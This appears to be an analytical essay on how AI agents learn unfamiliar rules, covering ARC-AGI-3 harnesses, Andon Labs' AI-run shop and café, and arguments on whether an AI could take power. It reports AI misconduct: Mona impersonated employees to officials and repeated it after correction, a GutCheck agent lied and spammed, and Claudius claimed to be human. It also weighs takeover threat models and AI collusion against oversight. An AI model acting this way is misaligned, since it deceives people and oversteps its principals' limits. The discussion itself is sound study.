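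OpenAI changed one setting to keep GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning and another, called compaction, to summarise old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%. People who get stuck score nothing for the levels they miss, which partly explains why the average is so far below 100%.

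OpenAI had an interest in showing that the low score was not due to its model. ARC Prize responded, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that it used a standard setup without any company's special settings so that models could be compared fairly. By September it was publishing results both with and without such settings. ARC Prize describes its Standard harness as minimal, with a model able to carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses context-management features designed by the model's own company, such as the two that OpenAI had turned on.

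The results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a lot with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. Astra may have needed the extra reasoning mainly to reconstruct things it had already worked out. More reasoning also made the Standard runs cheaper, because Astra finished games in fewer actions.

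Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that the 99.9% score relied on proprietary software that rival companies can't use. This is a good reason not to rank companies' models by that score. But the human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so a comparison with people should let agents do the same. Keeping earlier reasoning is also a general feature that gives agents no hints about the games.

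Some harnesses do contain such hints. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on other games. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with and without it. The harness's human designers had evidently given it a strategy that suited some games.

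### Agents that write down the rules

An agent can also remember what it has learned by turning it into an explicit model of the game. ARC Prize noticed that Astra did this without being told to, expressing the game's workings as logical rules and inventing a shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves.

In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness around this idea. The agent writes a program that predicts the next grid after each possible action. The harness runs the program on every past move and reports any wrong predictions so that the agent can correct its rules. Once the program predicts all the past moves correctly, the agent can use it to search for a good sequence of moves without using up any real actions. The harness then carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as the game does something the program did not predict.

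For example, the program may predict that a key will stay orange when it touches a certain tile. If the key turns blue, the harness cancels the remaining moves and the agent revises the rule. This is close to receding-horizon control, except that the harness follows a plan as long as its predictions hold, and the agent corrects its model as well as its plan when a prediction fails.

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of the harness to see which mattered. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions.

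| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete harness | 72.9% |
| No check against earlier moves | 62.3% |
| No tool for searching for plans | 59.2% |
| Rules written in ordinary prose | 58.8% |
| No stop when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

The biggest loss came when the agent continued a plan after its predictions failed. In one game, the player has to refuel, and each station works only once. The agent assumed it could reuse stations. Without the automatic stop, it made 42 more moves after the first sign that its model of the game was wrong, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

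In another game, an agent that didn't check its revised rules against the whole history changed them to fit the current level. Its program became better at predicting that level, but the share of all past moves that it explained fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. People can make the same mistake when they revise a theory to fit the latest surprise.

Results from Zeng and colleagues and from OpenAI allow a comparison of one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in four setups on the 25 public games.

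| What surrounds the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, which discards its reasoning | 13.3% |
| Same games, with reasoning kept and old material summarised | 38.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's harness for programming, with notes and the ability to run code | 62.3% |
| Schema | 96.7% |

Two different teams ran these tests, so small differences would mean little, but these differences are very large. The model was the same throughout, so most of what it lacked in July was a good way to store, check and use its discoveries. Memory explains only part of the gains, because Codex and Schema also supplied tools for calculation. Better models matter too, as Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, compared with Sol's 7.8%.

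Schema's scores need some caution because its designers could study the public games. The foundation excludes those games from its official rankings for this reason. It is also unclear whether the public games are easier or harder than the hidden ones, since the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* describes them as easier and ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder.

Schema also helped on another benchmark, DiG-bench, which consists of text games in which players must discover hidden rules. Players have a few lives and can lose one by giving a wrong answer. At medium effort, Astra won 11 of the 21 public games with a basic harness and 19 with Schema, and the number of lives it lost fell from 96 to 34. At maximum effort, it won 19 with the basic harness and all 21 with Schema. A good harness therefore seems to help an agent make fewer serious mistakes as well as fewer moves.

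### New rules or old knowledge?

A model may do well at a supposedly new game because it has practised on similar ones. The foundation suspects that this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 once used the correct colour code for those puzzles in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code. ARC-AGI-3 has been public since March 2026, so companies could have trained later models on its sample games or on imitations of them. Zeng and colleagues note that models whose training data ended before the release scored at most 30% with the basic harness. But those models are older and generally weaker, so their scores don't prove that Astra had practised.

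*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate learning from recall by using 20 invented text games with rules that nobody would guess. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, while working hard does not help. Each player attempts a game five times, or ten times for the five hardest, and gets a score after each attempt. An agent that relied on what it had read about offices would do badly at first and have to learn from the results.

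The clearest evidence that agents learn comes from comparing their scores with and without memory of earlier attempts. Li and colleagues ran Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 with a harness that wiped their memory after each attempt. Between the early and late attempts, Kimi K3's average score rose by 0.3 points and Opus 5's fell by 5.1. When the harness gave them the full record of earlier attempts, their scores rose by 16.9 and 11.4 points, respectively. If the models had only been recalling the rules from training, the record would have made much less difference.

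Opus 5 averaged 36.6 points even without a memory of earlier attempts, partly because it could use general knowledge to reason about the game and could learn during an attempt.

Li and colleagues also had 21 to 30 college students play each game. The table compares the students with some of the agents. OpenCode is a freely available programming harness, and Claude Code is Anthropic's.

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Gain from early to late attempts |
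|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Best five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

The best students reached higher peaks than any agent, as Li and colleagues emphasise, but this comparison is very demanding. The "best student" is whoever had the highest peak in each game, so the first row combines the best performances of up to 20 different people. Opus 5 in Claude Code still came within 2.5 points of that peak and had a higher average. The best agents also peaked above the average of the top five students, so they probably outperformed most of the other students.

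The leading students varied their moves more between attempts than the agents did. After a worse attempt, the students set a new personal record on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. Agents tended to find something that worked and keep doing it. In a game about making gems, one Opus 5 run explored too little. After several failures, it concluded that more valuable gems were impossible to make and kept making the ones it knew.

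Agents did better when success depended on long sequences of steps or exact calculation. In one game, they wrote programs to infer the hidden rules, while some students tested less or stopped testing. The students may have found testing too much effort, which is less of a limit for a machine.

Ten of the games tested whether players had learned a rule or only memorised what to press. The characters, objects or layout changed at every attempt, while the rule stayed the same. Li and colleagues compared how fast agents improved with and without these changes. With the changes, Opus 5's improvement fell only a little, from 4.1 points per attempt to 3.5, but Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 4.9 to 2.2. In a game about pleasing bosses, Opus 5 applied what it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, whereas Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. Some weaker agents kept choosing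 the same position on a menu after the menu had changed.

Knowing a rule was not always enough to use it well. In a game about a haunted inn, Opus 5 correctly worked out which rooms were dangerous for which guests. It then gave the first guests any room that was safe for them, which left no safe room for a later guest. On the next attempt, it kept rooms free for the guests with the fewest options.

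The way an agent stores its experience can also mislead it. After one failed combination in the gem game, a method that turns experience into written advice produced advice to avoid many other combinations, including one that would have worked. Summaries save space, but a wrong conclusion is hard to correct once the evidence is gone, and giving the agent the full record preserved that evidence. For Kimi K3, the full record scored at least as high as every method that condensed it, though for Opus 5 some of those methods scored higher.

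### What the games leave untested

These results are strong evidence that AI agents can learn unfamiliar rules. In small games, the best agents now learn from about as few moves as people do, provided the harness lets them keep what they have learned. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but declines to say it has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

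The games are also unusually forgiving. In ARC-AGI-3, nothing moves while the player is thinking, and the result of each action appears at once. Players can often undo an action, and human players could restart a level whenever they liked. At Mann Gulch, the fire kept advancing while the crew tried to understand it, and they could not start over. The limited lives in DiG-bench make mistakes more serious, but losing a life still has no consequences outside the game.

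Every ARC-AGI-3 game has a solution, because the ARC Prize Foundation kept only games that people had finished. A player who gets stuck therefore knows that it is worth continuing. In real projects, people often have to decide whether to stop, and a test in which persistence can always succeed provides little evidence about that decision.

The games mainly test four of the seven capacities that good improvisers seem to rely on: noticing, diagnosing, revising and remembering. They hardly test judging how much damage is acceptable in pursuing a goal, and an agent never has to persuade anyone. The characters in Learn2Play Bench follow fixed rules, so an agent can learn to please a simulated boss without earning a real person's trust. No opponent studies the agent's failures and changes the rules to stop it.

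The time scale is also short. Remembering why a key turned blue a few minutes ago is much easier than remembering a promise to a supplier for months. Agents running shops have often failed to remember such promises.

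## How do AI agents do when they run a real business for months?

Running a shop tests an agent's memory, because what the agent orders or promises in April may still matter in August. The feedback is also hard to interpret. If a candle doesn't sell, the price may be too high or the street too quiet, and no error message shows which. In April 2026, two AI agents began running small businesses, one a gift shop in San Francisco and the other a café in Stockholm.

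Both businesses belong to Andon Labs, an AI safety company in San Francisco. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, want to learn what agents can and can't handle in the real world and use the results to improve tests of AI systems, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). They expect AI-run companies to arrive anyway and would rather run the first ones themselves while watching every interaction. They also have a product to promote. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that in September the company announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand their businesses over to agents.

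Andon Labs started with vending machines. An agent called Claudius ran one at the headquarters of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It lost money at first, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let Anthropic's staff talk it into steep discounts. Wall Street Journal reporters later manipulated a vending-machine agent into giving away its entire stock. But by spring 2026, Andon Labs considered vending machines "too easy" for the best models, according to its launch announcement, quoted in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*.

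### What the agents did and what people did for them

| | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|
| Place | San Francisco | Stockholm |
| Agent | Luna | Mona |
| Model | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Google's Gemini, reportedly 3.1 Pro |
| Starting money | $100,000 | About $21,000 |
| Opened in 2026 | 1 or 10 April | 18 April |
| Sells | Books, candles, games, prints | Coffee, sandwiches, buns |

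Sources give different opening dates for the shop. The first date is from NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*, and the second is from Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*. The café's date is from Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026), and the version of Gemini is from Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*. Both businesses opened with weaker models than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which did so well at unfamiliar games later in the year.

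Andon Labs told Luna to open a shop and make a profit. Luna had a company credit card, internet access, email, a phone line and images from the shop's security cameras. It chose the name, logo, stock, prices and opening hours. It found painters on the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them when they finished. It hired a contractor to build the shelves. It advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and decided whom to hire.

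People did more of the work than the phrase "run by AI" suggests. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits and other legal matters, which Petersson said Luna sometimes struggled with. The company also legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. The employees unlock the door, fill the shelves and watch for shoplifters, but they don't handle sales. A customer has to pick up a telephone and tell Luna what he wants to buy, and Luna sets up the card payment.

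Accounts differ on who makes the daily decisions at Andon Market, a shop that the AI agent Luna is meant to run. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice on the shop's website, describes dozens of decisions a day, most of them made without human input. According to the post, Luna asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or a strategic question comes up. An SFGate reporter, quoted by Slashdot, thought that humans still had to rubber-stamp everything. Felix, a clerk at the shop, described something in between to IEEE Spectrum, saying he felt almost as if he ran the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist.

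Andon Labs provided the lease and starting money for a café in Stockholm. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that Mona then applied for the permits, wrote the menu, found suppliers and hired two people. The café also passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, which Fortune (2026) counts among the most rigorous in Europe.

Both agents completed most of the many different steps it takes to open a shop or a café. They had trouble mainly afterwards, when they had to keep the businesses running.

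### How much money has the shop lost?

Press reports of Luna's finances conflict. In April, NDTV reported that the shop had lost $13,000. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, which drew on a visit, reported only that Luna had spent about that much. Some of that money presumably went to stock that Luna could still sell.

The sources disagree more about how much Luna had lost by August. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, a summary of a New York Times article, reports that Luna was "down $62,000" after four months. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that the balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200, a loss of $38,800. In September, the German trade publication etailment (2026) reported that just over $60,000 remained.

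The statement that Luna was "down $62,000" in August is almost certainly a mistake for "down to $62,000". If Luna had been down $62,000, it would have had $38,000 left and would have needed to gain more than $22,000 by September, but etailment puts the shop's revenue for all five months at only about $20,000. SFGate's reporter, who saw screens in the shop that show its sales to the dollar, also wrote that the fund was down to $60,000.

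The business has probably lost more than the fund has. If the fund fell by $40,000 and also received $20,000 from customers, it paid out about $60,000. Five months of rent at $7,500 a month came to $37,500, and the AI cost about $20,000, which Andon Labs has to pay to Anthropic. Paying for both from the fund would have left only about $2,500 for stock, shelves, painters and wages, which can't be enough. Andon Labs must be paying some of the bills from another account.

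Counting only rent and AI, the shop spent $37,500 more than it took in. Its revenue covered little more than half the rent. Luna had calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article. Sales averaged about $133 a day. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely at the time.

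The $100,000 looks like a cap on Andon Labs' affordable loss, but before Luna sold anything, the company had already committed to $270,000 in rent over a three-year lease.

A visitor can see some reasons why sales are low. SFGate's reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and compared the stock to joke Christmas presents. Buying a can of Olipop soda required a phone call, during which Luna said the shop did not sell lollipops. Luna charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally costs $25. An employee said that many of the products came from Amazon, where customers could order them directly.

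The café's figures cover only its first few weeks. In May Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported more than $5,700 in sales since the opening, with less than $5,000 of the starting money left. Much of the rest had probably gone on equipment and other one-time costs, so the balance is weak evidence of whether Mona could make a profit. Daily Sabah thought the café was struggling, while PYMNTS, a site about payments, ran an article titled *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The café was still open in June, when a columnist visited it for Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026).

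### Would a person have done better?

Many shops run by people also lose money for months, because the owner pays for fittings and stock before the first customer arrives. Roughly a fifth of new American businesses close within a year, and others survive that year at a loss. Losing $40,000 in five months doesn't by itself show that Luna is a worse shopkeeper than a human beginner.

The comparison is unfair in both directions. A human owner might have refused to pay $7,500 a month for the premises, but Luna had no say in the rent. Andon Labs did not expect the shop to make much money, and learns from it even when it fails. On the other hand, newspapers around the world have given the shop free publicity, and some people presumably visit only because an AI runs it. Luna also draws no salary, although the model costs $4,000 a month, which is nearly as much as a salary.

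To measure the difference between people and agents, researchers would have to give several of each the same amount of money and similar premises, then compare their businesses after several months. One shop and one café can show that a certain kind of failure happens, but not how often. Luck matters too, and a second Luna might have found a better product in its first week. We also can't tell whether the differences between the two businesses come from Claude and Gemini, because the businesses differ in country, budget and trade as well.

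The individual mistakes are more informative than the balance, because bad luck explains fewer of them.

### The forgotten attendance policy

In August, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it, as Stan (2026) explains in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. The lateness continued until Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried it out.

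Luna still had the policy in storage and could find it when told to look, but a message from an employee who was running late didn't prompt it to do so. Better memory settings helped agents a great deal in ARC-AGI-3, but they would do less for Luna, because an agent also has to realise that something it wrote in the spring is relevant now. A human manager might also forget the wording of a policy, but would probably remember that it existed.

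Luna also made simpler mistakes. It scheduled nobody to work on opening day and had to get an employee to come in at the last minute. "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation," one employee, Kaia Rivera, told the New York Times.

### Kindness at the shop's expense

Employees arrived late 27 times, according to Entrepreneur, and Luna only replied with some version of "no worries" or "no stress". According to Stan, however, Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months before the dismissal. Luna may have answered each message kindly on the day and raised the pattern separately, but etailment also says that the 27 cases led to no warning, so the accounts are not fully consistent.

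Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. Although it had instructions to make a profit, it seems to have considered only the employee's convenience and overlooked the effect on the shop. It also hurt staff by posting an employee's salary in a channel that colleagues could read, and by messaging people late at night and at weekends. Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law.

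Petersson blames the losses on lenient management and a lack of business intuition. The lack of intuition is probably the bigger cause, since even punctual staff can't sell much in an empty shop. Leniency is a better fault than harshness when software is first being tried as a manager of people. Petersson also sees some good in it, and the staff praised Luna's flexibility about days off.

### Who checks how things are going?

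Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* quotes Andon Labs as saying that Luna "needed a nudge" before it decided what to do about an employee's lateness. Luna had found painters and interviewed staff without a nudge, so it doesn't lack initiative in general. Unlike those tasks, dismissing someone has no obvious next step, because on any given morning it is easier to let the matter go, and the case for acting appears only when somebody looks back over several weeks.

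Luna apparently did too little of this looking back. It was taking in about a quarter of its $500-a-day target, a gap that a plan should make visible. A harness could prompt an agent every Friday to compare its results with its plans and its own rules. That would be easy to try, and Andon Labs' single question about the employee worked at once. But the company had chosen to step back. Petersson said the oversight was meant to let the system show what it could do, not to steer it.

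### Candles, eggs and tomatoes

Both agents kept buying the wrong things. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then offered them for sale in the shop. It also bought so many candles that they made two headlines within three days, SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

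*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own report on Mona, the AI agent that runs the café. In the first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were also spoiling too fast, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put Mona's stranger purchases on a shelf in view of the customers and called it the "Hall of Shame".

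In both cases Mona responded only to the latest piece of feedback. The canned tomatoes would have kept longer, but they don't belong in a fresh sandwich. The agents in AdaPlanBench did something similar on household tasks when they fixed the newest problem and broke an earlier constraint.

Luna's repeated candle orders are harder to interpret, because a failure to learn and a failure to remember can look the same from outside. Luna may have failed to learn from slow sales, or it may have lost track of what it had already ordered, like the players in Sterman's beer game who ignored the cases on their way to them. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the shop's floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up, a small error that probably had nothing to do with learning or memory.

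The employees limited the harm from many of these mistakes. When Luna told the clerk to check something in the back, he sometimes ignored the request because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended, and the shop was better off for it. The experiments therefore test an agent together with helpful human staff. An agent whose employees did exactly as it told them would probably have done worse.

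### Simulated shops and a day in the app business

Andon Labs also tests agents in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine for an imaginary year and tries to end with as much money as possible. Unlike the shop in San Francisco, a simulation can put many models through the same year several times each. But programmers have to decide in advance how customers and suppliers behave.

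An agent running a simulated vending machine doesn't have to negotiate a lease or schedule staff. Its customers buy according to rules that it can discover and exploit, much as agents do in games. The real customers of the early vending machines looked for ways to get things free, and passers-by on Union Street can ignore a shop for reasons nobody has written down. Good simulated results may therefore show that an agent can keep accounts and reorder stock over a long period without showing that it can find something people want.

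Simulations can also reward the wrong habits. Petersson has mentioned tests in which more ruthless models made more profit. In a simulation, an agent that cheats a supplier faces only the penalties the programmers included, whereas a real shop might be sued or find that nobody in the trade will deal with it.

*GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a shorter trial with a real business and a stronger model. Bottleneck Labs gave an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol a live iPhone app called GutCheck, an unrestricted Mac, an email address and $350, and told it to grow the business as much as possible, immediately. The agent worked for 24 hours and used its tools 1,129 times. Users rose from 61 to 66, the app earned no new revenue, and $250.50 of the cash was left. The report's headline loss of $447 is much larger than the $99.50 drop in cash, so it must include something besides cash.

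The agent impressed the experimenters with its engineering and made several sound changes to the app. It then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers, and according to the report it lied and sent spam. One day is too short to judge a business, and it gave the agent little chance to learn what worked, since even a good advertisement may take longer than that to bring in a paying customer. Still, like Luna, the agent could build what it meant to sell but didn't find many buyers.

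### Initiative within limits

Mona wrote to the office that grants alcohol licences under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would respond faster to a human. After someone at the company told it to stop, it did the same thing under another employee's name.

Under mission command, a subordinate must serve the commander's intent and stay within the commander's limits. Mona was serving the intent, since a café can earn more with a licence, but it went outside the limits twice, the second time after being corrected. Perhaps it read the correction as a ban on using one particular name, but a human employee would almost certainly have understood that the objection was to impersonating people.

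Instructions as broad as "make a profit" or "grow this business" leave nearly all the limits unstated. When people give such instructions to other people, they rely on shared manners and fear of the law to supply those limits. An owner can write down more of the limits for an agent, but a written rule works only if the agent recalls it at the right moment and obeys it. Luna lost track of an attendance policy it had written itself.

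Limits in the tools themselves are more dependable because they don't rely on the agent's judgment. When an employee forgot her credit card and asked for an advance on her wages, Luna immediately offered to send the money through the payment app Venmo, but it had no Venmo account and couldn't send the shop's money. Mona's email account offered no such protection, because an agent that can write to officials can sign the letter with any name.

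A more capable agent makes this harder because it can find more ways to reach a goal, including ways its owner didn't think to block. The broad access that makes it useful also gives it more room to overstep. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Luna's owners would have welcomed an agent that acted without being asked, but a company can't safely delegate to an agent that also sets the limits of its own authority.

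## Does the need to adapt make a dangerous AI less likely to succeed?

Many researchers worry that an AI far more capable than Luna or Mona could ignore its limits in order to take power from humanity. Some sceptics reply that such an AI would fail for much the same reasons that Luna and Mona struggled. Their argument has four premises.

1. Nobody has ever taken power from the whole of humanity, so an AI that tried would be doing something unprecedented.
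2. People succeed at unprecedented things mainly by adapting as they go, and an AI would have to do the same.
3. Adapting takes fast feedback, good local judgment and mistakes that the actor can survive.
4. AI agents lack these things.
5. An AI that tried to take power would therefore probably fail.

Judgment depends on the agent, but whether it gets fast feedback and can survive its mistakes depends mostly on its surroundings. A better model may read a situation better, but that won't make customers decide sooner or make the authorities forgive a failed attempt. Progress in AI can therefore refute only part of the argument.

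### How new would it be?

Small groups have often taken power from much larger ones. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with fewer than 200 men, captured the ruler of the Inca empire, which had millions of people. The East India Company began in 1600 as an English trading firm, and about two centuries later it governed much of India. Like freeing the jammed wing on Skylab, an AI takeover would probably involve mostly familiar tasks, such as earning money and winning allies, in an unfamiliar combination.

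The conquests support the premise that people succeed at new things by adapting. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Hernán Cortés out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. He regrouped among local allies, came back the next year and took the city. He was also lucky, because smallpox had killed many of the defenders in the meantime. But he could adapt only because he was able to recover from his first defeat, and many other adventurers never recovered from theirs.

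A takeover could also happen gradually. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) outlines the usual case for worrying about AI before challenging it. In that outline, superhuman systems could take control by destroying humanity quickly, or by gradually gathering power and resources because they are better than people at getting them.

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025) discusses something like the gradual route. In it, Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, suggests that companies may have to let AI make all their decisions because their competitors do, which would leave human bosses only nominally in charge. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, agrees that companies will come to depend on AI. He compares this to their dependence on the internet, expects it to take decades, and isn't sure it is a safety risk.

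If people hand over control one decision at a time, an AI has to adapt only as much as any good employee does, and it gets plenty of practice. The sceptics' argument that the need to adapt would hinder a dangerous AI is therefore weak in this case. A slow handover does give people more time to notice that they are losing control, but each company may find it costly to be the first to stop.

### Does intelligence help with long plans?

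Barak and Edelman, both computer scientists, argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that an AI would gain little by trying to plan so much better than any person that it wouldn't need to adapt. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science, but they think extra intelligence helps less and less as a plan reaches further into the future.

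A supercomputer easily beats a rule of thumb at predicting tomorrow's weather, but for a day several months away it can do little better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman think the same is true of politics and business, because the results depend on large numbers of people who are hard to predict.

Barak and Edelman distinguish AI with short-term goals from AI with long-term goals. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal, because engineers can check the design before anyone builds it. Making a country richer over a generation is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy until it has played out. A takeover would need an AI with long-term goals, and its opponents would be people using short-term AI for engineering, research and security. Barak and Edelman imagine two firms competing, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and the other run entirely by AI.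 They expect the AI executive to have a small advantage at most.

Barak and Edelman draw some of their evidence from tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 above it, and mayors 0.6. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

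But their table shows that executives' scores rise with the size of the company, from 0.4 in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 in the largest, so this kind of ability seems to matter. People also differ from one another much less than a future AI might differ from all of them, so the Swedish scores are weak evidence about abilities outside the human range.

Barak and Edelman also point out that a program learning chess can return to an earlier position and try a different move, which nobody can do in the real world. Being unable to go back makes long tasks hard to learn by reinforcement learning. Suppose each action has a 2% chance of leading to a dead end. About 82% of attempts at a ten-step task will avoid one, but only 13% of attempts at a hundred-step task will, so on the longer task the program will seldom receive the reward it learns from.

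This part of the essay is partly out of date. According to the essay, reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and simple settings as of 2022. Companies now use it to train agents for long programming tasks. But nobody is going to let an AI attempt a takeover thousands of times and reward the attempts that work, so it would have to learn the skills from something else.

A more serious weakness is that the essay is about prediction, while people who do new things rely mostly on correction. When two yachts race across an ocean, neither crew can forecast the wind more than a week or so ahead, however clever they are. But the crew that notices each shift sooner and sets its sails better may still win by days. Similarly, an AI that planned a few steps, checked the result and planned again would not need a ten-year forecast. If the world is too chaotic for long plans, skill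 at correcting matters more, and an AI may become very good at that.

The best reply Barak and Edelman could give is that people would also correct their plans as they went, helped by AI systems with short-term goals. That reply depends on whether people can trust those systems. Cotra fears that AI systems whose goals conflict with ours might cooperate against human control instead of keeping one another in check. Barak and Edelman present their claims as more likely true than false, and they concede that they can't rule out an AI executive with superhuman intuition.

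### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reply differently to people who doubt that an AI could win. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare humanity to someone playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. That person can't predict Stockfish's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish, but he can still predict that he will lose. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book concludes that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it.

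Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the lack of a detailed story is not evidence of safety. On the day Skylab was damaged, nobody could have described the tether and the eyebolt, but it was reasonable to think that a skilled crew might find some way to free the wing.

But chess leaves out most of what the sceptics care about. The rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and every move takes effect at once. The two sides also start with equal material. A grandmaster who started a slow game with an extra queen would probably beat Stockfish, because a big enough material advantage makes up for less skill. People would also start a conflict with an AI at an advantage, since they control the power stations and the armies and have the legal right to switch it off.

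The comparison therefore assumes that intelligence counts for about as much in politics and war as it does in chess, which Barak and Edelman deny. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions they leave unsettled, including whether an AI with bad goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

### Thinking time and waiting time

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. One of these limits is the world's response to an action. Dasey points out in *AI Acceleration Has Natural Speed Bumps* that a proof checker can test a new theorem almost instantly, but a clinical trial must wait for patients to enrol and for their disease to progress.

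Narayanan thinks this also slows the development of AI. In slides on the same theme, he says learning from the internet is over and AI now has to learn by doing. His example is the self-driving car, which took decades. In his conversation with Cotra, he adds that the consequences of errors also matter. A research assistant that writes a poor report wastes a few minutes, but a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing wastes the customer's money, so people are less willing to let it learn from its mistakes.

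To see how much thinking faster can help, suppose a task takes 20 corrections, one after another. Each correction requires some thought about what to change and then a wait to see whether the change worked.

| | Thought per correction | Wait per correction | Total | Total if thinking is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 9 minutes | 1 minute | 200 minutes | about 22 minutes |
| Retail | 1 day | 6 days | 140 days | about 120 days |

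The software task takes about a ninth as long as before, but the retail task is only 14% shorter. Even an AI that needed no time to think would have to wait 20 minutes in the first case and 120 days in the second. If each correction takes T of thinking and W of waiting, faster thinking can speed up the whole task by at most a factor of (T + W)/W, which is 10 for the software task and about 1.17 for the retail task.

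Human oversight causes a large relative delay only when a task is otherwise fast. Suppose that in the same two examples a person has to approve every correction, and each approval takes five minutes. The fast AI's software task then takes 122 minutes instead of 22, a serious disadvantage against an AI that doesn't wait for approval. In the shop, the approvals add less than two hours to 120 days. People can therefore supervise an AI closely with little added delay wherever the world is slow to respond. Taking power would probably involve many such slow steps, because power depends on buildings, money, machinery and other people.

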